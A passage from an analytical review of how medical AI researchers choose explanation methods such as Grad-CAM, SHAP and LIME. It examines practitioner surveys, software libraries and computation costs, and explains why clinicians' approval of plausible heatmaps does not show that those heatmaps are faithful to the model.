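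$$\mathrm{FeatureAgreement}(E_a,E_b,k)=\frac{|T_k(E_a)\cap T_k(E_b)|}{k}$$

Here $T_k(E)$ is the set of $k$ features with the largest scores in explanation $E$, ignoring their signs. Two explanations that share three of their top five features score 0.6. Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign, or both.

Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and three simpler gradient methods. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. For photographs, agreement depended on the unit being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, whose calculations are similar, both scored superpixels and agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored individual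 pixels and had a rank correlation of 0.001.

Because of these disagreements, the choice of method can change what a reader concludes about a model, so it matters how people choose. The disagreements don't show which method is unfaithful, and some may only reflect different definitions of credit.

To find out, Krishna and colleagues ran an online study with 13 academics and 12 people from industry. Twelve of these 25 had also taken part in the interviews, although the paper's introduction calls them "another set" of data scientists, so the two studies cover 38 people rather than 50. Each participant saw five pairs of bar charts. Both charts in a pair explained the same prediction by a neural network that a criminal defendant was at high risk of reoffending, based on seven features such as age and number of prior crimes. The researchers picked cases in which the methods disagreed strongly.

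Participants who saw any disagreement could choose either explanation or answer "it depends", and they answered "it depends" 38% of the time. When Kernel SHAP was one of the two options, they chose it in 66.7% of disagreements. They chose gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the value of the feature, in only 7.0%. Industry participants favoured SHAP more than academics did (80% against 60%).

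The reasons fell into three main groups:

- **The method's reputation (33%).** Participants thought that one method was better in general because of its theory, its stability or how recently it had come out.
- **Intuition (32%).** One explanation fitted what they expected to matter.
- **Type of data (23%).** They considered LIME and SHAP better for tables.

The last percentage is doubtful, because Krishna and colleagues also report it as 7.5% for academics and 26% for industry participants. The two groups were nearly equal in size, so the combined figure should be about 17%.

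Popularity appears in the reasons for choosing Kernel SHAP, though not as a separate category. About a quarter of the reasons were that SHAP was more familiar, and another 36% were that it suited tables. One participant supported the second point by saying that "SHAP is more commonly used for tabular data", which is an argument from popularity even though it would count as a technical reason in a summary. The same could be true of some answers in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey.

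None of the common reasons participants gave involved a faithfulness score, but the participants had no scores to consult and no access to the network. The study is therefore better evidence of what people rely on when they have no measurements than of whether they would ignore available measurements.

### The 86% figure

An often-quoted result from the same study is that 86% of practitioners resolve disagreements with personal heuristics or don't know how to resolve them. Krishna and colleagues describe this in their introduction as 86% of the participants in their online study, but it is 12 of the 14 who encountered disagreements. Of the other 11 participants, five had never used explanation methods in their work, five said they did not encounter disagreements, and one declined to answer because they were not a practitioner.

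Seven of the 14 made what Krishna and colleagues call arbitrary decisions. One said that data scientists resolve disagreements by "picking their favorite algorithm", and another favoured LIME and SHAP because their software is well documented. At least one of the seven was less arbitrary than the label suggests, using rules of thumb based on results in research papers. Five more had no clear way to decide. The other two mentioned metrics such as faithfulness, but one said only that they "might try" this.

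Few participants used metrics, which fits the 2026 survey, but 14 people is too small a sample to support a percentage for practitioners in general. The 86% represents 12 people, just under half of everyone who took part.

### How far this applies to medicine

Very few of these people worked on medical AI. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 9.7% of the post-hoc users who gave a research area, or three out of 31, named healthcare and medicine. Krishna and colleagues' interviewees all came from technology and finance, and their online study added academics without saying how many, if any, worked in medicine. The choices in that study also concerned a small table of features, which resembles a risk score based on patient records. Grad-CAM wasn't one of the options, so the study provides no evidence about why someone would choose it for a scan.

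Clinical researchers may rely on ease and popularity at least as much as the participants in these studies. Krishna and colleagues recruited their industry participants through companies' explainable machine-learning groups, and Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed people with direct experience of explanation methods. If specialists often choose a method because it is popular or easy to run, a cardiology team that needs one heatmap for a paper probably does too. However, medicine has a stronger tradition of validating tests before use, which could make clinical researchers more demanding. The lack of faithfulness tests in dental and bone studies suggests that clinical researchers have not yet applied this tradition to explanations.

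Interviews in other industries found similar difficulties but don't establish why people choose a particular method. Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024), in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, in fields such as cars, insurance and online shopping. Some used SHAP or LIME, and seven complained that there was no standard approach to explanation. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who worked on language software. They said that a useful explanation mainly needs to be faithful and simple, yet 73% had low satisfaction with the methods they used, and evaluating the explanations was a major difficulty. People can evidently value faithfulness and still use a method without knowing whether it is faithful.

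No published survey or interview study appears to have asked developers of medical AI why they chose one explanation method over another. The closest is *Solving the explainable AI conundrum by bridging clinicians' needs and developers' goals* (Bienefeld, Boss and colleagues, 2023), which followed the design of a system at University Hospital Zurich. The system predicts delayed cerebral ischaemia, a loss of blood flow to the brain that can follow a burst aneurysm. Of the 112 participants, 108 were doctors and nurses and only four were developers: a data scientist, a product designer and two software engineers.

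The developers added Shapley values because they believed clinicians "must be able to understand what the model is doing". This is a reason to include some kind of explanation, but Bienefeld and colleagues don't report why the developers chose Shapley values. The clinicians found the values unhelpful and wanted to know whether the prediction made sense for the patient.

Two other studies interviewed medical developers and AI experts who could probably have explained how they choose an explanation method, but neither lists this among its topics. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth* (2026) interviewed six explainability experts and four developers of health apps about the limitations of tools such as LIME and SHAP and the practical problems of using them. *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI* asked eight AI experts what developers should tell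 clinicians about a system.

Without interviews, we have to rely on what clinical researchers write in their papers. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* describes Grad-CAM as the most commonly used method for images and "the de facto standard for medical images". The researchers then explain that it lets readers check whether a model focuses on meaningful anatomy, and apply it to their own chest X-ray model. Like Suara and colleagues, they mention both popularity and usefulness, so we can't tell which reason decided their choice. But other heatmap methods are useful in the same way, so of the two reasons, only popularity distinguishes Grad-CAM from them.

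Some clinical researchers give technical reasons instead. *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Breast Ultrasound Report Generation Using Vision-Language Transformers* uses Grad-CAM for the part of the model that processes images, LIME to explain individual cases by altering the input, and SHAP to measure the contribution of each feature. It presents Grad-CAM as suitable because its heatmaps can be compared with outlines of the tumour. This reason is more specific than popularity, but it concerns localisation rather than faithfulness, and heatmaps from almost any other method could be compared with the outlines in the same way.

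## How software, model type and precedent set the default

A clinical team usually thinks about explanations after it has trained its model. By then, its choice of model has ruled out some methods and made others almost effortless to apply. The team uses one from an existing software library and cites earlier papers to justify it. It could compare methods on faithfulness at any of these steps, but the project can go ahead without that comparison.

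### The model comes first

Every convolutional network produces the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs, so researchers don't have to retrain the model or choose a baseline image. They mainly have to choose which layer to use, usually the last convolutional one.

An explanation method can run on a model but suit it poorly. *MRxaI* (Blake, Chockler and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of explanation methods on brain MRI, cites a network for three-dimensional brain scans whose last convolutional layer had only 3 × 3 × 3 cells for a scan of 120 × 120 × 120 points. Each cell of the heatmap therefore covered 64,000 points, which is too coarse to be of much clinical use.

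Transformers compute attention weights as part of making a prediction, so mapping the last layer's weights takes almost no extra computation. Many models for pathology slides also compute attention weights, in their case to combine information from different parts of a slide. A digitised slide can measure 100,000 pixels on each side, too many for a network to process at once. Researchers therefore cut it into thousands of tiles, convert each tile into a list of numbers, and train a model to combine the lists, often with a single diagnosis as the label for the whole slide. In a common design, the model gives each tile an attention weight and bases its diagnosis on the weighted average of the lists. Colouring the tiles by weight produces a heatmap of the slide, although a large weight doesn't prove that a tile was important.

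Grad-CAM can't explain models that take tables of laboratory values or radiomic measurements. SHAP suits these models because the tables often have few features. Ten features have 1,024 possible subsets, which a computer can go through one by one, while an image cut into 50 superpixels has about 10¹⁵. For models that combine many decision trees, the Tree SHAP algorithm avoids going through the subsets.

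Abbas, Jeong and Lee (2025), in *Explainable AI in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found this division across 62 studies, with attention most common for text and other sequences. They attribute the dominance of SHAP and Grad-CAM partly to "broad compatibility across model architectures", but they didn't test this, and it doesn't explain Grad-CAM's popularity well. LIME runs on any model that outputs a score, so if compatibility were the main reason, LIME should be more common than Grad-CAM in imaging. A likelier explanation is that Grad-CAM is very easy to apply to a kind of network that imaging researchers use a lot.

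Abbas and colleagues also use the pattern to predict that SHAP-style scores will help most with tabular risk models, and that Grad-CAM will help with images if researchers also measure localisation. They present these predictions as hypotheses for future trials, but a team in a hurry could easily read them as a recommendation to keep doing what most studies already do.

### What an explanation costs to compute

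A forward pass runs an image through the network to get a score. A backward pass calculates gradients from that score, and takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass if it goes all the way back to the pixels. Grad-CAM's backward pass stops at the last convolutional layer, so it adds little time. The times below assume a network that takes 10 milliseconds per forward pass and processes one image at a time.

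| Method | Passes for one image | One image | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward, 1 short backward | About 0.01 seconds | About 10 seconds |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 1.5 seconds | 25 minutes |
| Kernel SHAP, 1,000 samples | 1,000 forward | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |

LIME with 1,000 altered copies needs as many passes through the model as Kernel SHAP, but the number of passes doesn't fully determine run time. *A comparative study of explainer modules applied to automated skin lesion classification* (Sun, Chakraborti and Noble, 2020) found that Kernel SHAP took about twice as long as LIME with the same number of samples.

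A thousand samples may also be too few. When Sun and colleagues divided a photograph of a skin lesion into 100 superpixels, the LIME and Kernel SHAP maps still changed between runs with 5,000 samples. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain a network that classified handwritten digits.

Blake and colleagues suggest that SHAP is less common for medical images "perhaps due to its computational cost". The table gives only limited support for this conjecture. Ten seconds per image is a burden for a team explaining every scan in a large test set, but not for one printing four heatmaps in a paper. Integrated gradients takes a second or two and is still much less common than Grad-CAM. Fewer than a quarter of the studies in Abbas and colleagues' review reported how long their explanations took, which would be odd if speed had often decided the choice of method.

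Speed matters more in some clinical settings than in others. Blake and colleagues point out that a surgeon may be waiting for a result in the operating theatre, whereas screening results can take days or weeks. A slower method would be acceptable for screening if it were more faithful.

### What the libraries contain

Python users install most of this software from PyPI, a public package index. The SHAP library installs with one command, and its PyPI page describes it as a way to explain the output of any machine-learning model. Captum does a similar job for networks built with PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning framework. Its PyPI page, *Model Interpretability for PyTorch*, lists integrated gradients, plain saliency maps and SmoothGrad among its methods.

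Two other libraries make Grad-CAM especially easy to use. The pytorch-grad-cam package contains Grad-CAM and many related methods, including Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM, the two variants that also appeared in the dental studies. MONAI, a PyTorch framework for medical imaging, has Grad-CAM and a few other heatmap methods built in, so a team that trained its network with MONAI may not need to install anything else.

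Three of these four libraries include a faithfulness test. Captum's infidelity function alters the input and checks whether the attribution scores predict the change in the output. The pytorch-grad-cam package can remove the highest-scored pixels and record how the network's confidence changes. SHAP has a benchmark module that masks features in the order of their scores. MONAI's visualisation tools have no equivalent. A lack of software therefore doesn't explain why so many studies skip the test. But the test is a separate step, and a researcher can get a heatmap without knowing the test exists.

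Quantus is a library built to evaluate explanations. A copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms lists more than 35 metrics in six categories and built-in support for Captum. According to its PyPI page, comparing heatmaps by eye is often not enough to decide which explanation method works best.

Far fewer people seem to use Quantus than the libraries that produce explanations. pepy.tech's *quantus* page lists 1,385 downloads in 30 days, and ecosyste.ms' *quantus* page lists 876 in an earlier month. Cloudsmith's *captum* page lists 59,740 downloads a week for Captum, or roughly 256,000 a month. ClickPy's *shap* page lists 7.5 million a month for SHAP, more than 5,000 times either Quantus figure. These counts come from different dates, so only their orders of magnitude are comparable.

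Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use a package. Servers that rebuild and test software install the same packages repeatedly, and SHAP's users include banks and online shops as well as hospitals. About two fifths of recent Quantus downloads were of superseded versions, which looks more like automated copying than new users. People mostly add stars by hand, as bookmarks, on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and Captum leads Quantus in stars by only about eight to one (5,144 to 621). Researchers may also test faithfulness without Quantus, because they can write a deletion test in a few lines of code. Even so, a gap this large fits the clinical reviews, which found many explanations and few tests.

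### One justification, traced to its sources

Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, give more reasons for their choice of explanation methods than most clinical papers do. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia on children's chest X-rays and COVID-19 on CT scans, then showed Grad-CAM and LIME maps to 26 clinicians, eight of them radiologists. They left out SHAP, writing that Grad-CAM and LIME had produced more stable and accurate explanations in their "initial experimental findings".

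Those experiments are the most relevant evidence the team mentions, because they involved the same two tasks. But the paper includes no data from them, so its case for the choice depends on three citations. A reader can't tell how many scans the team compared or how it measured stability and accuracy.

*Evaluating explainable artificial intelligence methods for multi-label deep learning classification tasks* (Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos, 2021) compared ten methods on satellite images. Ihongbe and colleagues cite it as finding Grad-CAM and LIME the most interpretable and reliable. That is accurate but leaves out a third method in the same group, occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the score changes. Kakogeorgiou and Karantzalos also noted that none of the three produces high-resolution maps, and that LIME and occlusion take a lot of computation.

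Satellite images also differ greatly from chest X-rays. One satellite image can show a forest, a river and a town, and have a correct label for each, whereas chest X-rays all show the same anatomy and may differ only in a faint shadow. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) raises the same concern about borrowing from within satellite imaging, cautioning that methods and metrics developed for ordinary photographs may not suit satellite images.

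The second citation is to a medical study, by Sun and colleagues, of skin lesions. Ihongbe and colleagues write that the study found Grad-CAM and LIME more reliable and that SHAP was "not the best for local accuracy". Sun and colleagues did criticise Kernel SHAP in those words, but they were just as critical of the other two methods. They judged LIME and Kernel SHAP about equally faithful, with LIME the less consistent. On one image, repeated runs of LIME highlighted the key patch of the lesion only half the time. They called Grad-CAM "hard to interpret" and found that its maps barely changed between labels when the network was confidently wrong. Much of this was based on looking at a small number of images, including nine for the main fidelity check.

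Their criticism of Kernel SHAP concerns the weight it gives to each altered copy of the image:

$$\pi(z')=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{|z'|}\,|z'|\,(M-|z'|)}$$

Here $M$ is the number of superpixels and $|z'|$ is the number left visible. With 50 superpixels, the 50 possible copies that show a single superpixel have a combined weight of 1, while the 126 trillion that show exactly half have a combined weight of about 0.08. The result therefore depends heavily on copies that show almost none of the lesion or almost all of it. Sun and colleagues argue that the network's score for a small piece of a lesion is probably wrong, and that this distorts the explanation.

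This concern is reasonable, but the phrase "local accuracy" is confusing here. Lundberg and Lee use it to mean that the scores fully account for the model's output, and they chose Kernel SHAP's weights to guarantee this. Sun and colleagues use it to mean how closely the simplified model matches the network near the original image. Ihongbe and colleagues repeat the phrase without saying which sense they mean, so a reader who knows the SHAP paper could think they are claiming that SHAP lacks a property it has by construction.

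The last citation is to Lundberg and Lee, who introduced SHAP. Ihongbe and colleagues credit them with finding that SHAP may give less stable explanations in complex image classification, but the cited paper doesn't report this. Its one image experiment, on handwritten digits, favoured SHAP. Lundberg and Lee used each method to choose pixels whose removal should make the network classify an "8" as a "3". Over 20 images, methods closer to true Shapley values shifted the prediction further. This result doesn't support the claim, though small, simple digits are weak evidence about chest scans.

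Ihongbe and colleagues also knew of a comparison much closer to their own work, which had applied the same three methods to COVID-19 CT scans. They rejected it as a guide because it lacked a clear evaluation measure and reached no definite conclusion, which left studies of satellite and skin images as their best available precedents.

Later in the paper they give another reason for their choice, writing that they ran the user study "due to the popularity of the LIME and Grad-CAM methods". This is a good reason for their purpose, since a study of how clinicians react to commonly used maps should include those maps. Their claim that Grad-CAM and LIME perform better than SHAP is weaker, and it wasn't necessary for the user study.

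Sun and colleagues had also picked their three methods for popularity, so a paper that cites them for the superiority of Grad-CAM or LIME is relying on a comparison that included only popular methods. A later team could similarly cite Ihongbe and colleagues' result as a reason to use Grad-CAM, since 19 of their 26 clinicians preferred it to LIME and six preferred LIME. However, the clinicians were comparing how understandable the maps were.

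### How far precedent and convenience explain the pattern

An early, famous paper is not enough to make an explanation method the default. Costa, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 Detection on Chest X-ray and CT Scan*, reviewed the 100 most-cited papers on their subject. The most cited, with 1,848 citations by July 2022, introduced COVID-Net, a network for chest X-rays. Its developers explained their predictions with GSInquire, a method from their own research group. GSInquire is not among the methods that Costa and colleagues name as common, which are CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME and layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the score back through the network layer by layer). All four have free implementations that run on many networks. That fits the idea that software matters more than fame, but it is one case, and GSInquire may have failed to spread for other reasons.

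Several reviews assert that ease of use drives adoption, but neither their counts nor Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey can separate ease of use from popularity or technical fit. A more direct test would track clinical use of a method after a major library adds it. If its use then rose faster than that of similar methods the library left out, convenience would be the likely cause.

The effect of peer reviewers is more speculative. Authors may add a Grad-CAM figure because they expect a reviewer to ask for one, or avoid an unfamiliar method because they would have to defend it. Some journals publish reviewers' reports, so someone could count how often reviewers ask for a heatmap, name a method, or ask whether the heatmap is faithful.

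Abbas and colleagues' review gives a small indication of what evaluators expect. They scored studies on a ten-point checklist that included one point each for using an explanation method, justifying that choice and evaluating the method's fidelity. A study needed only five points to qualify, so it could be included without justifying its method or evaluating fidelity. Of the 62 studies included, 16 measured fidelity, although the review's abstract describes such research as absent. That is a much higher share than in dentistry or bone disease, perhaps because the review favoured studies that evaluated interpretability, usability or trust.

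### The case for a default

Using the same method as everyone else makes results easier to compare. A reader who has seen many Grad-CAM maps knows that the soft edges come from a coarse grid and not from the disease. Standard settings also help, because small changes to them can greatly affect the explanations. Sun and colleagues found that LIME became far more consistent when they replaced one measure of distance between images with another. If a paper reports "LIME with default settings" and the version number, readers at least know what the team did.

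Popular methods also have better-known weaknesses. For example, Blake and colleagues cite evidence that two images that look identical to a person and have the same label can produce very different Grad-CAM maps. A new method may have no recorded failures only because few people have examined it.

Shared code should also reduce mistakes. Sun and colleagues got no Grad-CAM map for one of their nine images and traced the failure to the softmax, the final step that converts a network's scores into probabilities. When the network is almost certain, the probability hardly responds to small changes, so the gradient falls to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues had defined Grad-CAM using the raw score before the softmax, which avoids the problem. A well-maintained library makes such errors less likely but can't always prevent them, because the user still chooses which output to explain.

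Most default settings come from work on everyday photographs, and researchers rarely adjust them for medical use. Blake and colleagues point out that a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and against any background, whereas brain scans all look much alike. A network trained on such uniform images may react strongly to a grey patch because it has never seen one, and LIME and SHAP both depend on altering the image with such patches.

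These advantages justify including Grad-CAM in a study, but not excluding other methods. Blake and colleagues used it as the baseline for judging four others. Three were worse than Grad-CAM at marking brain tumours, which supports the default, but the fourth, a less familiar method called ReX, overlapped the radiologist's outlines somewhat better.

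## Why expert approval does not expose an unfaithful method

Many clinical teams check heatmaps less formally than Blake and colleagues did, by showing some to doctors and asking whether the highlighted areas look reasonable. Such expert opinion is the most common form of validation in cancer imaging. Doctors know where disease tends to appear, but they can't see what the network computed, so their answers measure how plausible the heatmaps look.

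### What clinicians are asked

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method, used in 20 studies. The studies assessed whether clinicians understood the explanation (41 studies), trusted the model (36), made better decisions (36), preferred one method to another (28) or found the explanation useful (23). Only 11 considered whether explanations protect against wrong predictions. The review has no category for faithfulness, which makes sense because clinicians can't observe it.

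The answers were mostly favourable. Among the studies that measured each outcome directly, 25 of 33 reported a positive effect on understanding, 24 of 33 on trust and 20 of 22 on usefulness. The studies were mostly small, with a median of ten clinicians, and Ud Din and colleagues rated about 60% of them at high risk of bias.

In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) asked 30 neurosurgeons to rate heatmaps for a network that graded gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on MRI. The average ratings correlated at 0.59 with a plausibility score, which measures how much of the heatmap falls on the tumour and gives more weight to the types of MRI scan that matter most to the network's accuracy. The surgeons' agreement with one another was 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

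One surgeon said they would distrust a system that relied on areas outside the tumour, but would be "very reassured that the system is telling me that". This reasoning is sensible if the heatmap is faithful. If it isn't, the surgeon may reject a sound model or accept a faulty one because of how the map looks.

### How an uninformative method wins

Suppose researchers have 100 models that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Seventy use signs in the lungs, and the other 30 rely on a shortcut, such as a marker that one scanner prints in the corner of the image. A clinician sees a heatmap for each model and approves the heatmap if it highlights the lungs.

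| Explanation method | Approved, 70 sound models | Approved, 30 shortcut models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Always highlights the lungs | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The clinician would rank the second method first, even though its output doesn't depend on the model at all. The faithful method loses 30 approvals because it reveals 30 faulty models. Asking more experts wouldn't help, since a thousand radiologists who all agreed would produce the same totals. A randomisation test, which scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the heatmaps change, would show that the second method is unfaithful because its heatmaps would stay the same.

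A team with only one model can make the same mistake. If a faithful heatmap highlights the marker, the team may blame the explanation method, switch to one whose maps look more sensible, and publish those. It is unclear how often this happens.

Real methods are less extreme, but Jin and colleagues' results show that plausibility and faithfulness scores can diverge. They also ran a deletion test on the glioma network, scoring each method by how much faster the network's accuracy fell than with a random map. DeepLift, which compares the network's activity on an image with its activity on a reference image, had the highest plausibility score for correct predictions (0.83) but scored only 0.16 on the deletion test. LIME scored 0.23 for plausibility and 0.51 for deletion. Across all 16 methods, the rank correlation between the two scores, calculated from the published figures, is about 0.02, so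 the plausibility ranking gave almost no indication of how well a method would do on the deletion test. Deletion tests have their own flaws, so these results don't prove that LIME was more faithful.

Expert disapproval is also hard to interpret. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, radiologists complained that heatmaps were "very broad and generic". Five of the seven fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. The maps may well have been poor, but a faithful map would also have been broad if the network had used muscle texture across a wide area.

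### Scoring heatmaps against ECG guidelines

Written guidelines can make the expert's standard more consistent. *Beyond Local Inspection* (Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues, 2026) used them for electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity as a line. Each heartbeat appears as a tall spike, the QRS complex, with flatter stretches on either side. Guidelines tell cardiologists where to look for each condition. For example, they look for ischaemia (reduced blood supply to the heart muscle) in the ST segment, the flatter stretch just after the spike, and for a bundle branch block (a delay in the heart's electrical signal) in the spike itself.

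The team trained four networks on PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,799 ECGs, to detect ischaemia, two kinds of bundle branch block and atrioventricular block. All four were accurate, with AUCs between 0.93 and 0.99. The team then explained the networks' correct positive predictions with 13 gradient-based methods. These included integrated gradients and two versions of SHAP, but not Grad-CAM or LIME.

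For each method, the team lined up the heartbeats and calculated coverage, the percentage of the positive scores that fell inside a region marked by two cardiologists. A larger region would catch more of the scores by chance, so they rescaled the result against a random map:

$$\mathrm{NCov}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}-\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{rand}}}{100-\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{rand}}}\times 100$$

A score of 100 means that everything fell inside the region, 0 means that as much fell inside as expected by chance, and a negative score means that less did. LRP in the table stands for layer-wise relevance propagation.

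| Method | Right bundle branch block | Ischaemia |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with SIGN | 80.9 | 41.5 |
| Gradient × input | 85.4 | 15.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 94.4 | −14.6 |
| DeepSHAP | 86.9 | −37.7 |
| LRP | 95.6 | −54.0 |

Nine of the 13 methods fell below chance for at least one condition. A team that tried integrated gradients only on bundle branch blocks would have thought it excellent.

The main cause is probably that several of these methods multiply the gradient by the height of the signal, or by its difference from a baseline. The ST segment is close to zero, so it gets a low score even if the network is sensitive to it. A black baseline suppresses the scores for air on an X-ray in much the same way. SIGN replaces the height with +1 or −1, so a flat stretch can score highly. With this change, the share of LRP's scores in the ST segment rose from 4.6% to 63.8%.

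Gumpfer and colleagues say that they measured clinical plausibility and not faithfulness, and they ran no deletion or randomisation test. A method could score well by highlighting the ST segment even if the network ignored it. They conclude that "Popularity is therefore a poor guide to reliability", which is fair if reliability means consistent agreement with the guidelines, but their results don't show which of the popular methods are unfaithful.

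The comparison is still informative. Every method explained the same network on the same recordings, so the gap between 4.6% and 63.8% must come from the methods. Unless the two versions of LRP measure different kinds of influence, at least one misrepresents which parts of the recordings the network used.

Which version of LRP is misleading depends on whether the network uses the ST segment. Gumpfer and colleagues think it probably does, because the networks are accurate and earlier work on the same design found that relevance was concentrated in the ECG leads that guidelines recommend. But that finding also came from explanation scores, so it isn't independent evidence. If the network detected ischaemia mainly from the T wave, the bump after the ST segment, ordinary LRP could be the more faithful version.

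The link with signal height is worrying whatever the guidelines recommend. Integrated gradients scores had an average correlation of 0.69 with signal height, and the team found that methods of this kind produced similar patterns for all four conditions. A map that highlights the same peaks for every disease reveals little about how the network recognises each one.

### Whether clinicians notice a faulty model

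A heatmap that exposes a shortcut helps only if someone acts on it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians do, in a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Participants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They saw three cases with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the participants also saw heatmaps.

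Without any AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table gives the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heatmaps improved accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have slightly increased the harm or undone more than half of it, but they clearly didn't undo all of it.

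In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs of age, such as low bone density, which could have warned clinicians of the bias. Many evidently missed the problem or didn't let it change their diagnosis. Radiologists whose only task was to inspect the heatmaps would probably have caught more of these errors, but the people in this study were more like clinicians using a model on a busy ward.

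Later results are mixed. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that directly tested whether explanations make clinicians safer. Two reported a benefit, and both used explanations designed to discourage automatic agreement, for example by presenting contrasting arguments. Two reported harm. In one of these, clinicians preferred SHAP in 58% of comparisons between methods, but having a favourite explanation didn't protect them, and they agreed with the model on 86% of the deliberately misclassified cases. In the other, with 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations lowered accuracy.

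Experience may help physicians resist incorrect AI advice. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes dermatology experiments in which experienced physicians did so better than lay participants. This is encouraging, although doing better than lay people is a low standard.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) compared visual and written explanations of chest X-ray diagnoses. Twenty-eight physicians and five medical students rated eight explanation formats, and a diagnosis with no explanation, from 1 to 5. A box around the disease combined with a written report scored highest for understandability, at 4.18. Heatmaps scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24).

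Half of the diagnoses shown to participants were wrong, and half of the participants trusted the wrong ones. Even with the top-rated format, 32% of the participants' own diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Comparisons between formats are not very reliable, because participants saw only one correct and one incorrect diagnosis per format, and some X-rays may have been harder to read.

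The ratings also can't show whether the explanations were faithful, because Wagner and Schlippe assembled examples from public datasets and several published systems instead of explaining one working model. One example pairs a diagnosis of atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) with a report that never mentions it and describes a small pneumothorax.

None of these experiments isolates the case that matters most here, an explanation that looks sensible but has nothing to do with the model. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* comes closer. Its researchers shuffled the features and scores in ten explanations of recommended insulin doses without telling the clinicians. But experts first checked that none of the shuffled items resembled a plausible clinical scenario, so the study tests whether clinicians notice implausible explanations,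 which should be much easier.

### When agreement with anatomy is a fair test

Clinicians could reply that they need explanations they can use, and that faithfulness to millions of calculations is a concern for engineers. *AI agents in Alzheimer’s disease management* argues that clinicians need explanations that fit accepted medical reasoning, not an account of every computational step. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, holds that deciding when to trust a model depends at least as much on clinical plausibility as on performance figures. On this view, agreement with anatomy is a legitimate test of the model and the explanation together.

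Asking experts whether a map looks plausible is a legitimate test, but passing it means less than failing it. An implausible map is a reason to investigate, because the fault could be in the model, the explanation method or the expert's expectations. Wienholt and colleagues' maps of the chest tube were useful because they gave such a reason. A plausible map means more the more often the method would have produced an implausible one for a faulty model.

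In the invented example, a model has a 30% chance of relying on a shortcut before anyone sees a heatmap. A plausible map from the faithful method reduces that chance to zero, while one from the method that always highlights the lungs leaves it at 30%. A method that exposed half of the shortcuts would produce 85 plausible maps from 100 models, 15 of them from faulty models, so the chance would still be 18%. Expert approval is therefore good evidence only if someone has already shown, by other means, that the method exposes shortcuts in similar models.

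Jin and colleagues also recommend testing faithfulness first, then checking whether plausible maps accompany correct predictions. In their own data, correct predictions mostly did not come with more plausible maps. Occlusion on the glioma task did best, with a median plausibility score of 0.55 for correct predictions and 0.24 for wrong ones, but the two groups overlapped too much for a surgeon to tell them apart reliably. On a second task, detecting torn cartilage in the knee, no method gave significantly more plausible maps for correct predictions.

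The relationship can also change between hospitals. Chapagai and colleagues kept only the half of their DenseNet's positive findings whose Grad-CAM maps were most concentrated on the chest. On X-rays from Hanoi, this reduced the share of findings that were false positives from 57% to 50%. At the hospital where they had trained the network, it raised the share slightly, from 64% to 65%. Selecting by the network's confidence instead reduced the share in Hanoi to 42%. Their measure is cruder than a radiologist's judgement, since a map can be concentrated on the chest and still highlight the wrong part of a lung. Even so, a hospital that wants to use plausibility as a warning sign should first check that it works on its own patients.

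The reply is strongest when a heatmap is used only to direct attention. If it leads a radiologist to a nodule they would have missed, it has helped the patient whether or not it shows how the network reached its prediction. Localisation is then the right measure, and researchers should compare the heatmap with the boxes drawn by a network trained to locate nodules.

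## How faithfulness is measured and where the measures fail

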